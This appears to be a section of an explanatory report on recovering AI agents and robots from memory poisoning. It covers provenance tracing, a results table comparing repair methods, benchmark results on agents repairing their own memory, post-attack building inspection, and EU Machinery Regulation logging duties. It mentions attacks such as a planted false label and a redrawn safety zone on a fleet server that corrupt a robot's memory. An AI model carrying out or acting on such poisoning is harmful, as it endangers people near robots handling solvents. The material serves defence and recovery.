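**Tracing what came from a false memory** requires the links to earlier entries that a full provenance tag contains. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, follow such links forward from a known false memory to the claims, plans, actions and new memories that depended on it. An entry isn't suspect merely because the agent stored it later, so the record of the spill in the loading bay would be kept.

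The method also keeps an entry with independent support, but one source is enough, even if it supports only part of the entry. Suppose the robot has stored "the scrubber's tank holds 40 litres of water" and a level sensor confirms the 40 litres. The method could then keep the whole entry, even though the sensor hasn't confirmed that the liquid is water. To avoid this, a robot would need to check each part separately.

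**Restore or rebuild.** Wang and colleagues compared repairs on 150 failed tasks in shopping, travel and customer support. Every method except the last two broad deletions received the benefit of tracing or of a language model's judgement about what to fix:

| Repair | Failed tasks corrected | Corrected tasks that failed again later | True memories kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace the links and redo only the affected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% |
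| Trace the links and redo nearly all steps | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% |
| Let a language model decide what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% |
| Wipe the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% |
| Delete every memory the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% |

Redoing only the affected steps took an average of 5.7 calls to a language model, compared with 24 for redoing nearly all of them. For a robot that handles solvent, the lower failure rate from redoing nearly all the steps would usually justify the extra computing. Outdated memories were the hardest to repair. When only the affected steps were redone, 78.1% of the corrected tasks involving outdated memories failed again, which suggests that cases like the revoked rule about aisle 4 would be hard to repair this way.

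The study is less informative about the scrubber's tank than its title suggests. Of the 143 derived memories that the tracing flagged, the method classified 141 as having other support and suspended none. The good results come mostly from deleting the original errors and redoing the work that produced them.

Asking the agent to clean up its own memory is less reliable. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents a general request to repair their memory, without telling them which entry was false. Across 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model, the agents removed the poison in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but they removed it without losing a required true memory in only 56.1%. With the same memory system and language model, that rate was 93.26% under one agent program and 23.97% under another, so a robot's owner can't infer it from the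 model alone.

Such measurements are new. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works in June 2026. Only 27 offered any way to roll back a memory, and none reported how well recovery worked after corruption or what resources it required. They also warn that summarising destroys the links needed for tracing. Without those links, staff may have to suspend every permission and label that the robot stored after the attack, keep the warnings, and rebuild the rest from new observations.

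Someone has to inspect the building, because correcting the robot's memory cannot take solvent out of the scrubber or move the drum away from the heater. The inspection includes testing the scrubber's tank, checking the floors it cleaned, and confirming the drum's contents from a source other than its label. Until the contents are confirmed, the drum's entry should read "contents unknown, treat as flammable", because an empty label might give the safety filter no reason to keep the drum away from heat. After the inspection, staff can repeat the jobs that went wrong, in simulation or under supervision, before the robot works alone again.

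### What EU law will require

Finding the bad entry is easier if the robot has kept a record of who changed what. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, makes some of these records compulsory. It applies from 20 January 2027, and Hansato's *EU Machinery Regulation 2027* (2026), a guide for importers, notes that there is no transition period. Some reports still give 14 January, the date before a correction in July 2023. Robots placed on the EU market before 20 January 2027 remain under the older Machinery Directive.

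Annex III of the regulation contains the relevant duties:

- Manufacturers must adequately protect software and data that are critical for safety against accidental or intentional corruption.
- The machine must collect evidence of any legitimate or illegitimate intervention in its software, and of changes to the installed software or its configuration.
- Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard, where the circumstances and risks call for it.
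- The log of interventions and of safety software versions must cover five years after each upload.
- For safety systems based on software in machines whose behaviour evolves, the machine must record data about safety-related decisions and keep it for one year.

These duties fit an attack through the fleet server fairly well, because a zone that the safety filter relies on is probably safety-critical data, and redrawing it is probably a change of configuration. They fit the sticker attack badly, because nobody intervenes in the software when the camera reads a false label, so the duty to record interventions may not apply. The duty to protect critical data might apply if the robot uses the label to decide what is safe. An owner who wants to trace a poisoned sighting will therefore need a fuller record than the intervention log.

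The EU's AI Act won't fill this gap soon. Ståhl and Romani (2026) explain in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, took machinery out of the part of the Act that applies directly to high-risk systems. The European Commission has until August 2028 to move the AI-specific safeguards into the Machinery Regulation.
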